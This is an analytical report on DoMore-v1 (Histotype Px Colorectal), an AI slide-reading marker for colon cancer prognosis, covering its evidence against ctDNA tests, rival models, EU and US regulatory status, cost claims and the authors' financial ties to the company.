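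The same data are stronger evidence that ctDNA predicts benefit from chemotherapy. Among patients with low slide scores, the hazard ratio for chemotherapy was 0.20 in those with ctDNA and 0.92 in those without it. The ratio between these is 0.22, with a rough interval of 0.13 to 0.37, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. Bias could still explain at least part of it, because patients have to stay free of relapse long enough to start chemotherapy. Those with ctDNA often relapse within months, so some of the worst cases end up in the untreated group. The researchers found similar trends when they left out relapses in the first three months.

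Two trials are addressing the bias by randomising patients without ctDNA to chemotherapy or surveillance. VEGA in Japan compares surveillance with three months of CAPOX in high-risk stage II and low-risk stage III colon cancer. CIRCULATE-North America includes a similar comparison in high-risk stage II and stage III disease. Ramaker and Strickler described both trials as ongoing in November 2026.

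### Missed relapses, speed and cost

A single blood test misses a large share of relapses. Among the GALAXY patients studied for HIBRID, 48% of relapses and deaths within two years were in people who had tested negative. In DYNAMIC-III, the proportion was about 40% over three years. The CIRCULATE test, which tracked a median of only two mutations per patient, detected 31% of the patients who relapsed within three years. Its developers designed it to avoid false alarms, and 98% of the patients who stayed well tested negative.

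Some cancers that remain after surgery shed too little DNA for a blood test to detect. In BESPOKE, an American study that repeated the test over time, the test found ctDNA in 96% of patients whose cancer came back in the liver and 76% of those with a recurrence in the lung. It found ctDNA in only three of six patients whose cancer came back near the original tumour. A slide-reading model doesn't depend on how much DNA a tumour sheds, so in principle it could help where the blood test is weakest. Nobody seems to have checked whether DoMore-v1 identifies patients who go on to have lung or local recurrences.

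Repeating the blood test catches some of the relapses that the first test missed. Mitsuru Yokota, a surgeon at Kurashiki Central Hospital in Japan, described to VJOncology in 2026 a group of GALAXY patients who had no ctDNA four weeks after surgery but had it at twelve weeks. Chemotherapy was associated with better disease-free survival in this group. Patients who were negative both times did well with or without treatment. But a second test delays the decision, and each extra test adds to the cost.

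DoMore-v1 is faster than a blood test, and its result could be ready with the pathology report. Blood for a tumour DNA test should be drawn only after the patient has recovered from the operation, because damaged tissue releases a lot of normal DNA in the first week. It was drawn after a median of three weeks in CIRCULATE and after five to six weeks in DYNAMIC-III. A tumour-informed test also requires sequencing the tumour, which adds time and cost, according to *Validation of a methylation-based, tissue-free MRD assay in colorectal cancer patients*.

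Insurers do not always pay for ctDNA tests. German statutory insurers do not routinely cover commercial tests, according to NCT Dresden's *Blood test improves treatment decisions for colon cancer*. Japan approved the test used in GALAXY for bowel cancer in June 2026, but had not set a price or agreed to reimburse it as of Ramaker and Strickler's review. A slide test needs no new sample or sequencing, so each extra patient should cost the laboratory less to test, whatever the company charges.

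### Could the slide decide who has a blood test?

Since slides are quick to analyse and blood tests are expensive, hospitals could use CAPAI first and then test the blood of only the patients at higher risk, who are more likely to have ctDNA. In the GALAXY patients, testing only the intermediate-risk and high-risk groups would have cut the number of tests from 1,082 to 545 and found about 108 of the 162 patients with ctDNA.

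That would save money but rarely change treatment. Most high-risk patients already have a reason to have chemotherapy. A positive result would not justify stronger drugs on present evidence, and patients with a negative result would still have a 19% risk of relapse or death within two years, too high for most doctors to advise skipping treatment. This approach would also miss the 54 low-risk patients with ctDNA, who might then go without chemotherapy.

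Testing the low-risk group makes more sense if its members would otherwise skip chemotherapy, which is what Oslo University Hospital has proposed. Doctors would have to test ten such patients to find one with ctDNA. In CIRCULATE, 36% of ctDNA-positive patients assigned to chemotherapy had a recurrence within three years, compared with 62% of those under observation. If the same held for the 54 patients in GALAXY, chemotherapy would prevent about 14 recurrences, or one for every 38 blood tests. This estimate is based on a comparison of 41 patients, so the true number could be much higher or lower.

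False positives are a risk in this group. A test that wrongly flags 2% of cancer-free patients does little harm when 26% of those tested have ctDNA, but false positives make up a larger share of positive results when fewer patients have it. The American COBRA trial had this problem with a tumour-agnostic test in low-risk stage II colon cancer. Of seven patients who tested positive and had no treatment, three tested negative six months later, which suggests that some had no cancer left after surgery. CAPAI's low-risk group includes stage III patients, and 10% of the group tested positive in GALAXY, so the problem should be smaller there. Confirming a positive result with a second blood sample would still be a sensible precaution.

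A negative blood test does not show that the low-risk group can safely go without chemotherapy, either. The group's 7.1% rate of relapse or death in GALAXY includes patients who had chemotherapy and patients who did not, followed for a median of less than two years. The proposal also depends on chemotherapy still working when doctors start it after ctDNA appears. Yokota's results at twelve weeks are encouraging. In ALTAIR, most patients tested positive months after surgery, and the results suggest that treatment started much later may not work, at least with the drug tested.

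## What have other slide-reading models found?

Other research teams have built slide-reading models for the same treatment decision. Like DoMore-v1, these models separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. Some teams also report that their model shows who benefits from chemotherapy, but none of them tested this in a trial that randomly assigned bowel cancer patients to chemotherapy or observation.

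### What the models look for

HistoNav comes from the company Oxford Cancer Biomarkers. Xu, Fotheringham and colleagues (2026), in *HistoNav*, trained it on deaths from colorectal cancer in QUASAR 2, the trial in which the Oslo researchers had tested DoMore-v1. The software links each tile to its neighbours, so it can use how tissue is arranged across the tumour. Besides the stained slides, the network receives the patient's age and sex, the tumour's site, pT and pN, which makes it closer to CAPAI than to DoMore-v1. The paper nevertheless describes HistoNav as working entirely from slides.

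Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed SurvFinder using data on relapses in stage II patients at a cancer centre in Guangzhou, China (*Multiview deep-learning-enabled histopathology for prognostic and therapeutic stratification in stage II colorectal*). They first trained a network to predict relapse, then looked at the tiles it relied on. In patients who stayed well, the largest group of these tiles showed tertiary lymphoid structures, which are clusters of immune cells that resemble small lymph nodes. They then trained further networks to find the clusters and predict relapse from their appearance, size and distance from the tumour. A pathologist can check on the slide whether the clusters are there, but can't check DoMore-v1's score in this way because it comes without an explanation.

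Two other models measure features that pathologists already use. SÉMIL, from La Trobe University in Australia, assesses the tumour's outer edge. Some tumours push outwards along a smooth front, while others spread into the surrounding tissue in strands and small groups of cells, which is a worse sign. Pathologists struggle to classify these patterns consistently, according to the university's *AI tool helps predict bowel cancer relapse risk*.

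The other feature is the tumour–stroma ratio, the share of supporting tissue (stroma) in the tumour. *Automating tumor-stroma ratio quantification in colon cancer patients from the UNITED study* (Heilijgers, Polack and colleagues, 2025) used software to label each pixel as one of 11 tissue types. The software then moved a one-millimetre-wide window across the tumour and recorded the highest share of stroma. Pathologists call a tumour stroma-high if they estimate more than 50% stroma. The software gives higher values than people do, so the researchers set its cutoff at 77%.

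In *A Retrospective Analysis using Deep-Learning Models for Prediction of Survival Outcome*, Li, Jonnagaddala and colleagues (2021) trained CRCNet on patients' survival. It scores tumour and stroma separately, and classes patients as high-risk if both scores are high.

In the table, TCGA is The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection of tumour data. MCO is a collection from Australian patients who had surgery between 1994 and 2010.

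| Model | Training label | Patients | External validation | Hazard ratio | Patients without chemotherapy | Benefit of chemotherapy tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoMore-v1 | Death from the cancer | 2,473 to develop, 1,122 to test | QUASAR 2 | 3.84 | 453, as part of CAPAI | Only as part of CAPAI, not randomised |
| HistoNav | Death from the cancer | 1,763 | SCOT, TCGA | 2.35 in SCOT, 5.46 in TCGA | No separate results | No |
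| SÉMIL | Growth pattern at the edge | 1,220 with stage II | MCO, DYNAMIC | 2.84 in MCO, 2.10 in DYNAMIC | No separate results | No claim made |
| SurvFinder | Relapse | 1,604 | Two Chinese hospitals, TCGA | 8.23 in the training hospital | Included | Yes, not randomised |
| Automated tumour–stroma ratio | Tissue type | 853 | UNITED | 1.67 | 428 | Compared treated patients only |
| CRCNet | Survival | 1,117 | TCGA | 2.84 | 415 | Yes, not randomised |

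### Why the hazard ratios cannot be ranked

The studies count different events. DoMore-v1 and HistoNav are tested on deaths from the cancer, SurvFinder on relapses and deaths from the cancer, and CRCNet on deaths from any cause. The stroma study counts relapses and deaths from any cause. A marker of how aggressive a tumour is will usually have a lower ratio if the events include deaths that have little to do with the tumour, such as those from heart attacks.

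The studies also differ in cancer stage. SurvFinder's patients all had stage II disease, while the HistoNav, CRCNet and stroma studies mixed stages II and III. In a mixed group, part of a model's ratio can come from detecting more advanced disease, which the pathologist has already reported. HistoNav also takes the stage as an input.

The size of the groups also affects the ratio. HistoNav's pooled ratio of 4.61 compares the 9% of patients at highest risk with the 80% at lowest risk. Comparing two extremes gives a larger ratio than splitting all patients in half.

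SurvFinder's 8.23 is the largest ratio, but it comes from the hospital that supplied the training data, where each patient's prediction came from a network trained on other patients. Zhao and colleagues also excluded patients who had died of unrelated causes, which a doctor could not do in advance. They set the threshold between high and low risk separately for each group of patients, using that group's outcomes. A hospital cannot do this for new patients, but a threshold fixed at the first hospital still separated the risk groups in all the others.

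A fairer measure of SurvFinder is how often it gives a patient who relapses a higher score than one who does not. It did so 83% of the time in the training hospital, 81% in the two other Chinese hospitals and 71% in TCGA. The Chinese patients each had at least three slides and those in TCGA had an average of 2.4, whereas DoMore-v1 needs only one slide per patient.

### How well do the results hold up in new patients?

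HistoNav's pooled ratio includes 225 patients from QUASAR 2, whom the researchers had kept out of training. The other patients came from TCGA and from SCOT, a trial that compared three and six months of oxaliplatin-based chemotherapy. The largest test group was the 413 patients from SCOT. Their ratio was 2.35, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 6.61, so chance could explain the result. Only 22 of the 413 were in the high-risk group.

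The low-risk result in SCOT is also less useful than it looks. After five years, 93.7% of low-risk patients had not died of the cancer, compared with about 92.4% of all 413 patients. A low-risk result therefore raised a patient's estimated chance of not dying of the cancer by little more than 1 percentage point.

Xu and colleagues emphasise a different figure, that 96.1% of patients classed as low-risk will not die of the cancer. Their results table, however, gives 96.1% for everyone outside the high-risk group, including intermediate-risk patients, and 94.6% for the low-risk group alone. Adding the intermediate-risk patients should lower the percentage, so the two figures cannot come from the same counts. The pooled five-year survival of 93.2% is a safer guide to the low-risk group.

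The paper's description of its patients is also doubtful. It says they had stage II or IIIA disease and counts 943 as stage IIIA. That stage normally requires a pT1 or pT2 tumour, and only 253 of all the patients had one, so most of the 943 must have had more advanced stage III disease.

SÉMIL's results were weaker outside the hospital where the team developed it. In *AI-Assisted Risk Stratification in Stage II Colorectal Cancer*, Magisson, He and colleagues report a hazard ratio of 4.73 at that hospital, 2.84 in MCO and 2.10 in DYNAMIC, the trial of treatment guided by blood tests. Across all 1,220 patients, the ratio was 1.98 after adjustment for tumour depth, mismatch repair and the number of lymph nodes examined.

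SÉMIL also separated patients by risk within the group that American guidelines already class as high-risk, with ratios of about 3 to 3.5. This could be useful because doctors have to decide whether to give these patients chemotherapy. The ratio was highest, at 3.96, when both the software and a pathologist classified the tumour as infiltrative. Patients had an intermediate risk when the two disagreed, so the software may work better as a second opinion than as a replacement for the pathologist.

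The automated stroma measurement had the smallest ratio, 1.67, which fell to 1.45 after adjustment. The adjusted result was no longer statistically significant with a window of 1.5 or 2 millimetres instead of 1. The researchers also derived the 77% limit from outcomes in the UNITED patients themselves, although it was close to the limit from earlier work.

The stroma software could not analyse 219 of 1,072 slides (20%), mostly because of artefacts or poor focus, although pathologists could still score them. DoMore-v1 failed on about 2% of the QUASAR 2 patients, but those slides came from a single specialised laboratory.

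### How hospital records can create a false benefit

Confounding by indication arises when the reasons for giving a treatment also affect the patient's outcome. Doctors give chemotherapy more often to young, fit patients, which makes the drugs look better than they are, and to patients with dangerous tumours, which makes the drugs look worse.

The two effects can differ between a model's risk groups. Suppose chemotherapy lowers every patient's risk of death by 20%, and a hospital has 200 high-risk and 200 low-risk patients.

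- **High-risk group:** half the patients are fit, with a 30% risk of death without chemotherapy, and half are frail, with a 50% risk. Nearly everyone has a reason for treatment, so fitness decides who gets it. Doctors treat 90 of the fit patients and 10 of the frail ones.
- **Low-risk group:** half the patients have a worrying feature, such as a blocked bowel, and a 12% risk. The other half have a 6% risk. Doctors treat 70 of the patients with the feature and 30 of those without it.

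| | Deaths with chemotherapy | Deaths without it | Apparent reduction | True reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk group | 25.6% | 48.0% | 47% | 20% |
| Low-risk group | 8.2% | 7.8% | None | 20% |

A researcher with these records would conclude that the model identifies the patients who benefit, even though the drugs work equally well in both groups. An interaction test would not help, because with enough patients the false difference would be statistically significant. Adjusting for fitness and bowel blockage would solve the problem in this example, but hospital records rarely contain everything a doctor considered.

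### The claims about chemotherapy benefit

CRCNet's results follow this pattern. In TCGA, the hazard ratio for chemotherapy was 0.2 in the high-risk group and 1.1 in the low-risk group. Li and colleagues concluded that the model could help select the patients who benefit. But a ratio of 0.2 implies a reduction in deaths more than four times as large as QUASAR found, and the dataset had only 42 deaths.

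The treated patients were also significantly younger than the untreated ones in both datasets, which makes chemotherapy look better when the event is death from any cause. But in MCO, 27% of treated patients had pN2 disease, compared with 7% of untreated patients, which makes it look worse. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern after dividing the patients by age, stage and other features, but only one feature at a time.

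In MCO, chemotherapy overall had a hazard ratio of 0.7 in the high-risk group, which was not quite statistically significant. The effect was significant only when the researchers analyzed fluorouracil separately. They did not report an interaction test. A rough test based on their confidence intervals suggests that, if chemotherapy worked equally well in high-risk and low-risk patients, chance would produce a difference between the groups at least as large as the one they found about 27% of the time in MCO and 6% in TCGA.

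No one appears to have confirmed CRCNet's claim since, although its code is public. *Development and validation of a deep learning-based pathomics signature for prognosis* (Lou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made a similar claim for a different model, also based on data from past hospital patients.

Zhao and colleagues tested their claim more thoroughly. In all three Chinese hospitals, high-risk patients who had chemotherapy relapsed significantly less than those who did not, while low-risk patients showed no significant difference. The researchers also ran the interaction test and found no interaction in the largest group, from the training hospital, but a significant or nearly significant one in each of the other two. Frailty should matter less here than for CRCNet, because the study counted relapses and not deaths from other causes. But doctors chose which patients had chemotherapy, and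 Zhao and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

Heilijgers and colleagues suggest that patients with stroma-high tumours benefit less from chemotherapy, but their study does not show this. Among treated stage III patients, 65% of those with stroma-high tumours were alive and free of disease after three years, compared with 79% of the others. But stroma-high patients would also be expected to do worse without treatment, and the researchers did not compare treated with untreated patients in each stroma group.

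That comparison would be difficult in UNITED, because the mean age of stage III patients was 65 for those treated and 77 for those untreated. The randomised evidence from QUASAR also does not support the claim, since the only hint of a difference was towards more benefit in tumours with more stroma. A follow-up study, UNITED II, is meant to have enough patients to test this.

*HIBRID*, the Dresden study, also compared patients whose doctors had chosen their treatment. HistoNav has no such comparison. It "guides" chemotherapy decisions, according to its paper's title, but the paper's comparison table lists the trial of benefit as pending.

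A slide-reading model for pancreatic cancer, PANCprAId, has stronger evidence behind it. The ASCO Post reports that Beaufils and colleagues trained it to predict whether a patient would do better on gemcitabine or on mFOLFIRINOX, a combination of drugs. They tested it on 313 patients from a trial that had assigned the two treatments at random. The difference in disease-free survival between the treatments depended significantly on the model's prediction (interaction p = 0.003), according to a summary from France's Institut national du cancer. The result concerns a choice between two treatments in a different cancer, but it shows that a slide can contain information about how well drugs will work.

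### What the models agree on

All the teams found that slides contain prognostic information that the usual staging report lacks, but how much is less certain. The adjusted hazard ratios run from 1.45 for the stroma measurement to 3.04 for DoMore-v1, apart from SurvFinder's 8.23. Xu and colleagues state that HistoNav also adds to staging, but their main paper gives no adjusted hazard ratio for it.

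The tumour's border also seems important in several models. SÉMIL was built to assess it, and SurvFinder relies heavily on immune cell clusters 1 to 4.5 millimetres outside it. The budding and contact with fat that Reitsam and colleagues linked to high scores occur mainly at the border too. DoMore-v1 largely leaves out the border and the tissue beyond it, so combining DoMore-v1 with one of these models might improve the prediction.

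The models seem better at finding patients who will do well than those who will do badly. The paper reports that only 19% of the patients HistoNav classed as high-risk died of the cancer. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend the current version only for identifying patients who might skip chemotherapy. The evidence on DoMore-v1 suggested the same conclusion.

Even when studies agree, a particular marker may not hold up. An earlier marker from Danielsen and colleagues in Oslo combined the amount of stroma with the DNA content of the tumour's nuclei. Xu and colleagues report that it divided about 1,000 stage II patients into groups with five-year survival of 90%, 83% and 73%. But Li and colleagues cite a later analysis in which the marker's stroma measure did not significantly predict outcome.

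### Has anyone compared the models directly?

No study appears to have run DoMore-v1 and any of these models on the same slides. Xu and colleagues write that HistoNav outperforms several molecular tests on hazard ratios, but they took the other tests' figures from separate publications. They could not run the competing slide models because they did not have access to the trained versions.

The closest thing to a comparison comes from QUASAR 2. DoMore-v1 reached a c-index of 0.674 there without training on any of the trial's patients. HistoNav averaged 0.592 on patients left out of each round of training, even though it had trained on others from the same trial and also used their pT and pN. This suggests that DoMore-v1 ranks patients better, but the figures cover different subsets of the trial. The SCOT slides would allow a fairer test, because neither model trained on them.

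## Can hospitals use it now, and what would it cost or save?

Hospitals in the European Union have been able to buy Histotype Px Colorectal since 2022, but in the United States it is for research only. No guideline appears to recommend it, and the hospitals known to have it are testing it or preparing to introduce it. DoMore Diagnostics expects it to save a lot of money but does not seem to have published its calculations.

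### The CE mark and the new EU regulation

To sell a medical test in the EU, a manufacturer needs a CE mark, which is its declaration that the test meets EU requirements. DoMore Diagnostics announced its mark in late May 2022, according to 360Dx's *DoMore Diagnostics Obtains CE Mark for AI Algorithm* (2022).

At almost the same time, on 26 May 2022, the EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) replaced an older directive that let manufacturers of most tests certify their own products. The IVDR requires a check of higher-risk tests by a notified body, an organisation that an EU government has authorised to assess medical products. The marker has its CE mark under the old directive, according to a partnership announcement from Proscia, an American pathology software company. The mark therefore does not mean that an outside body has examined the evidence.

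Self-certified tests can stay on sale for a few more years if the manufacturer meets certain conditions. It must have signed its declaration before 26 May 2022, as Casus Consulting's *IVDD Legacy Device Transition Period Ends* explains. Other deadlines depend on the test's risk class, which runs from A (lowest) to D. For class C, the manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2026, according to DNV's *Class C IVD manufacturers*, and sign a contract with one by 26 September 2026, according to SGS's *Is your Class C IVD transition on track* (2026). It can then sell the self-certified test until 31 December 2028. For class D, the manufacturer had to apply by May 2025 and must stop selling the test by the end of 2027, according to Johner Institute's *IVDR transitional periods*.

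In both classes, the manufacturer may not make significant changes during the transition. For example, DoMore Diagnostics could not replace its neural networks with a newer type without first getting certification under the IVDR.

The marker most likely belongs in class C, because rule 3 of the regulation puts cancer tests there. *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)* suggests class D for new AI markers that predict patients' outcomes, and cites rules 1 and 2. This looks like a mistake, because those rules deal with infectious agents and with blood and tissue typing.

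DoMore Diagnostics does not appear to have said publicly whether it met the deadlines. If it missed them, it can no longer sell the marker in the EU under the 2022 declaration. A hospital can check by asking the company for its contract with a notified body or its new certificate.

*Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, a review published in July 2026, lists the product as approved in a table. Its text says the marker "was a CE-IVD product", but it also describes other companies' current products in the past tense, so the wording doesn't necessarily mean that the product has been withdrawn. Sectra's *Histotype Px® Colorectal*, a page in the Swedish company's online marketplace for pathology software, also offers the marker with a CE label. Neither source shows that the manufacturer met the 2026 deadlines, because the review's search ended in February and vendors supply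 the text of their own marketplace pages.

### The position in the United States

Outside the EU, the marker is for research use only, according to Proscia's announcement. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* identified only four AI products authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for reading cancer slides, three for prostate cancer and one for cervical screening.

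It is uncertain how hard American approval would be to get. Aldea and colleagues expect the FDA to put such markers in class III, which requires its most demanding review. In July 2025, however, the agency authorised ArteraAI Prostate in the lower class II. That test uses slides and clinical data to estimate the risk from prostate cancer. The decision could help DoMore Diagnostics, although Artera had evidence from several large randomised trials.

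### What guidelines and ESMO require

DoMore Diagnostics said in its report on CORDIS that it expected to make its first submission to a clinical guideline in 2025. It acknowledged that the marker needs more validation before guidelines include it and insurers pay for it.

An article by Furuseth on an ESMO website says that the "first AI digital biomarker test" has entered the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres. That test is Artera's, and the footnote refers to the prostate cancer guideline, but a hurried reader could assume the article means Histotype Px. DoMore Diagnostics supplied the article, and ESMO states that it does not endorse the content.

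ESMO published its own requirements for AI markers in November 2025. A panel of 37 experts voted in four rounds, and a requirement needed the support of at least 75% to count as consensus. For markers trained directly on patients' outcomes, the panel distinguished two kinds of claim:

- **C1, prognostic:** the minimum evidence is a retrospective analysis of good hospital or trial data, with a comparison against established prognostic markers.
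- **C2, predictive:** researchers must compare at least two treatment groups, such as treated and untreated patients, within each class of the marker.

The experts agreed that a C2 marker for a new treatment needs a prospective trial. For standard treatments such as adjuvant chemotherapy, a majority thought prospective validation might be necessary, but they did not reach consensus. Some evidence could come from past patients, if researchers specified the analysis in advance, adjusted for differences between the groups and confirmed the result elsewhere. ESMO Daily Reporter's *The first ESMO guidance for AI-based biomarkers* is stricter, describing randomised trials as the ideal for C2 markers and stating that hospital data should never replace data collected prospectively.

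The same software can fall into C1 or C2, depending on what its maker claims. Sectra's marketplace page says the marker gives a "risk-profile", which is a C1 claim, and the studies in QUASAR 2 and the Netherlands provide the kind of evidence the panel asks for in C1. The ASCO Post reported that Arsela Prelaj, the discussant of the Dutch study and a member of the ESMO panel, put CAPAI in C2 because it informs treatment decisions. The evidence falls well short of what a C2 claim requires. Only the Japanese GALAXY analysis compared treated and untreated patients by CAPAI group, and it did not report an interaction test.

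Even as a C1 marker, DoMore-v1 does not yet meet the panel's requirement that results stay the same across scanners and laboratory methods. In QUASAR 2, at least one patient in ten changed class when the researchers used a different scanner. Aldea and colleagues also ask for a check that predicted risks match observed ones, and for validation in patients like those treated today. The Dutch patients, who had surgery between 2015 and 2019, are closer to today's patients than those in QUASAR 2, few of whom would now get capecitabine alone for stage III disease.

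The ESMO framework requires a marker to have a CE mark, but the mark alone is not enough. The panel also expects hospitals to monitor a marker's performance continuously after they adopt it.

### Where hospitals are trying it

Linden (2024) names four partners that were validating the marker: University Medical Center Utrecht and Erasmus MC in the Netherlands, Gustave Roussy in France and Ohio State University in the United States. Furuseth says that institutions in Britain, Mexico, Denmark and Norway are evaluating markers of this kind. These are studies, usually on stored slides from patients whose treatment ended years ago.

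The plan closest to everyday care is in Oslo. Oslo University Hospital and DoMore Diagnostics are building CAPAI into Sectra's pathology software, with money from the Norwegian Cancer Society. Pathologists would then get the result in the program where they view the slide. The project will also add warnings for poor images and study the costs and benefits. The patient organisation NORILCO is taking part.

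Oslo University Hospital has also announced a clinical study, led by Andreas Kleppe, in which pathologists' findings and the AI result would together guide treatment. The study aims to show that this benefits patients (*ICGI will lead the world's first clinical study using AI*). No results appear to be available yet.

DoMore Diagnostics has distribution agreements with Sectra, Proscia and PathAI, another American software company. Proscia's platform, Concentriq Dx, can run programs from other companies, according to Pathology in Practice's *DoMore Diagnostics and Proscia partner on personalised treatment for colorectal cancer patients*. Such agreements make the marker easier to install, but they do not show how many hospitals have installed it.

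### One patient's path from surgery to consultation

For example, a surgeon completely removes a colon cancer from a 62-year-old patient. The pathologist finds a pT3 tumour and cancer in two of 18 lymph nodes, which makes it stage III. Laboratory tests show that mismatch repair is working normally. Under current guidelines, the usual next step is three months of CAPOX.

In a hospital that uses the marker, a technician scans one of the tumour slides the laboratory has already made. Someone checks that the image is sharp and free of folds and pen marks. The software then takes a few minutes to class the prognosis as good, uncertain or poor. Combining this result with the pathologist's findings gives the CAPAI group.

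CAPAI's developers grouped patients with exactly 12 examined lymph nodes with those who had fewer, while guidelines treat only fewer than 12 as the warning sign. Sectra's page gives the two categories as ">12 or <12", which leaves out patients with exactly 12. A laboratory would have to know which group the software puts them in.

The test report gives a risk profile and an estimate of five-year cancer-specific survival, according to IT Digest. If that estimate comes from patients who had chemotherapy, it does not show how a patient in CAPAI's low-risk group would do without it. The Dutch figure for untreated low-risk patients, about 6 deaths from the cancer per 100 patients within three years, is a better guide.

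The oncologist could explain that the outlook is better than the stage alone suggests and that chemotherapy would probably save 1 to 3 patients in 100 like this one. The oncologist could also say that nobody has tested omitting chemotherapy on the basis of this result. Aldea and colleagues argue that patients should be told when AI plays a part in planning their treatment. For this patient, skipping chemotherapy would mean departing from the guideline. The result is easier to use where guidelines leave the choice open, such as for a stage II patient with one minor risk feature, or where a patient already has doubts about treatment.

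### What a hospital needs

Only laboratories that already scan their slides can use the marker without new hardware, although the company advertises that it requires none. Other laboratories need a scanner, storage for files that can reach several gigabytes each, software to manage the files and staff to run the system. According to CORDIS, the company has developed a cloud-based portal. A hospital that used it would need to check how patient data are protected.

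Inspecting slides by eye may not be enough for quality control. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* describes a check for blurred areas that developers built into MSIntuit, a program that looks for signs of defective mismatch repair. Pathologists could not see the blur, but the program performed worse without the check.

A new laboratory also has to confirm that the software's thresholds suit its own stain and scanner. MSIntuit's developers do this with 30 slides from tumours known to have the defect, since another laboratory test gives the right answer within days. A marker of survival can't be checked this quickly, because the laboratory would have to wait years to see which patients die. The practical alternative is to scan the same slides locally and on a scanner used in the validation studies, then count how many patients change class.

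### Could it spare 250,000 patients a year?

DoMore Diagnostics estimates that the marker could take up to 250,000 patients a year out of chemotherapy and save €4 billion, according to CORDIS's *Diagnostic software for reliable personalised cancer treatment*. The number of patients can be reconstructed by multiplying four quantities:

patients spared = operations × share who now have chemotherapy × share of those at low risk × share who then skip it

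The table uses fixed values for the number of operations a year (about 1 million, the company's figure) and the share of patients at low risk (41%, as CAPAI classified them in QUASAR 2). The other two quantities vary.

| Patients who already have no chemotherapy | Spared if all low-risk patients skip it | Spared if half of them do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 410,000 | 205,000 |
| 20% | 328,000 | 164,000 |
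| 40% | 246,000 | 123,000 |
| 50% | 205,000 | 103,000 |
| 60% | 164,000 | 82,000 |

The company's figure matches the third row, although the company may have calculated it differently. Reaching that figure would require about 60% of all patients to be having chemotherapy now, and every low-risk patient among them to forgo it.

The real share is probably smaller. In the DYNAMIC trial, 28% of stage II patients on standard care had chemotherapy. If that were typical, if 70% of stage III patients had it and if the two stages were equally common, 49% of all patients would have chemotherapy, and the marker could spare at most about 200,000 patients the treatment. That figure assumes that every hospital in the world scans its slides. In countries that use less chemotherapy, such as the Netherlands, the marker would spare a smaller share of surgical patients.

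Chemotherapy would have helped some of the 250,000 patients whom ICT&health described as spared "unnecessary treatment". At the Dutch risk of 6.3%, and if chemotherapy removes 20–40% of that risk, omitting it for 250,000 low-risk patients would lead to roughly 3,000 to 6,000 more deaths from the cancer within three years. It would also prevent about 500 deaths from side effects at the rate seen in trials, or 2,500 at the company's estimate of 1%.

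### Would it save money?

A saving of €4 billion across 250,000 patients is €16,000 each. Furuseth told Linden that the saving could reach €70,000 per low-risk patient, from avoided chemotherapy and its complications. If that were the average, the total would be €17.5 billion, so the two claims are compatible only if €70,000 applies to a few very expensive cases or health systems.

The saving depends heavily on how often chemotherapy puts patients in hospital. Suppose a course of treatment costs €6,000 and a hospital stay €8,000. If half of patients are admitted, as the company assumes, each course avoided saves €10,000 on average. If 13% are admitted, as on standard treatment in DYNAMIC-III, it saves about €7,000. The move from six months of treatment to three has also reduced the possible saving.

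The price of the test must be subtracted from the savings, and the hospital pays it for every patient tested, not only for those found to be at low risk. DoMore Diagnostics does not seem to have published a price. Linden reports that similar tests for other cancers cost about €4,000 and that this one is meant to be cheaper. At €4,000, testing all 1 million patients would cost €4 billion, as much as the claimed saving.

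Testing only patients who would otherwise have chemotherapy is more economical. If 41% of them are at low risk and all of those skip treatment, a €4,000 test costs about €9,800 per patient spared. If only half skip it, the cost rises to €19,500, more than the €16,000 saved by avoiding chemotherapy. At €1,000 per test, these costs fall to €2,400 and €4,900, and the marker would probably pay for itself. A full calculation would also include the cost of treating the extra recurrences, which can be high once the cancer has spread.

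No proper economic studies have appeared yet. Selsjord (2024) reported in March that the company would use part of its new EU funding to collect data on the economic benefits, and the Oslo project was still planning such analyses in 2026. The savings figures were circulating well before either effort could provide evidence for them.

### Who pays for the work, and who stands to gain?

The European Innovation Council chose DoMore Diagnostics as one of 42 companies from 1,083 applicants and offered it up to €10 million. Of this, €2.5 million is a grant. The other €7.5 million is "equity matching", an investment in return for shares, made alongside other investors. The company profile *DOMORE DIAGNOSTICS AS* lists equity of about 22 million kroner, or just under €2 million, at the end of 2024, so most of this investment had probably not arrived by then. The profile, last updated in January 2026,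 also lists ten employees and 42 shareholders.

Public money also paid for much of the research. The funders include the Research Council of Norway and Health~Holland, a Dutch body that supports partnerships between companies and public institutions. Health~Holland sponsored the Dutch study.

Several of the marker's leading researchers would profit if it sold well. In the disclosures for the Dutch study by Bakker and colleagues, Ole-Johan Skrede, Sepp De Raedt, Tarjei Hveem and Andreas Kleppe report owning shares in DoMore Diagnostics and being involved in its patent applications. De Raedt also works for the company, and Kleppe is leading the planned clinical study of its product. Two other authors, Lao Saal and Andreas Berg Storsve, list the company as their affiliation but do not appear in the disclosure statement.

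The table shows the extent of these ties across the studies. Every row except the first gives the number of authors who had shares in the company or worked for it according to the 2025 abstract, so some ties may have begun after the study.

| Study | Led from | Authors with ties to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Skrede and colleagues, marker in QUASAR 2 | Oslo | Five declared a patent application |
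| Kleppe and colleagues, CAPAI in QUASAR 2 | Oslo | At least three |
| Nakamura and colleagues, GALAXY | Japan and Oslo | Four of 20 |
| Two American abstracts | Ohio State University | One on each |
| Bakker and colleagues, untreated patients | Utrecht | Seven of 17 |
| Dutch abstract on the marker and ctDNA | Utrecht | Six of 20 |

So none of the main studies of the marker is fully independent, though the Ohio abstracts come closest. Independent groups have shown that other models can find prognostic information in slides, and independent trials have measured the effect of chemotherapy, but none of this work tested this product.

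Financial ties do not make the results wrong. The Oslo researchers fixed their main analysis before they could link slides to deaths, and the Dutch outcomes came from a national registry that the company does not control. The division of work that CORDIS describes for the Utrecht and Stavanger papers also protects against bias, as long as the company does not know which patients died when it assigns the risk classes. The Dutch abstract does not state whether the company knew.
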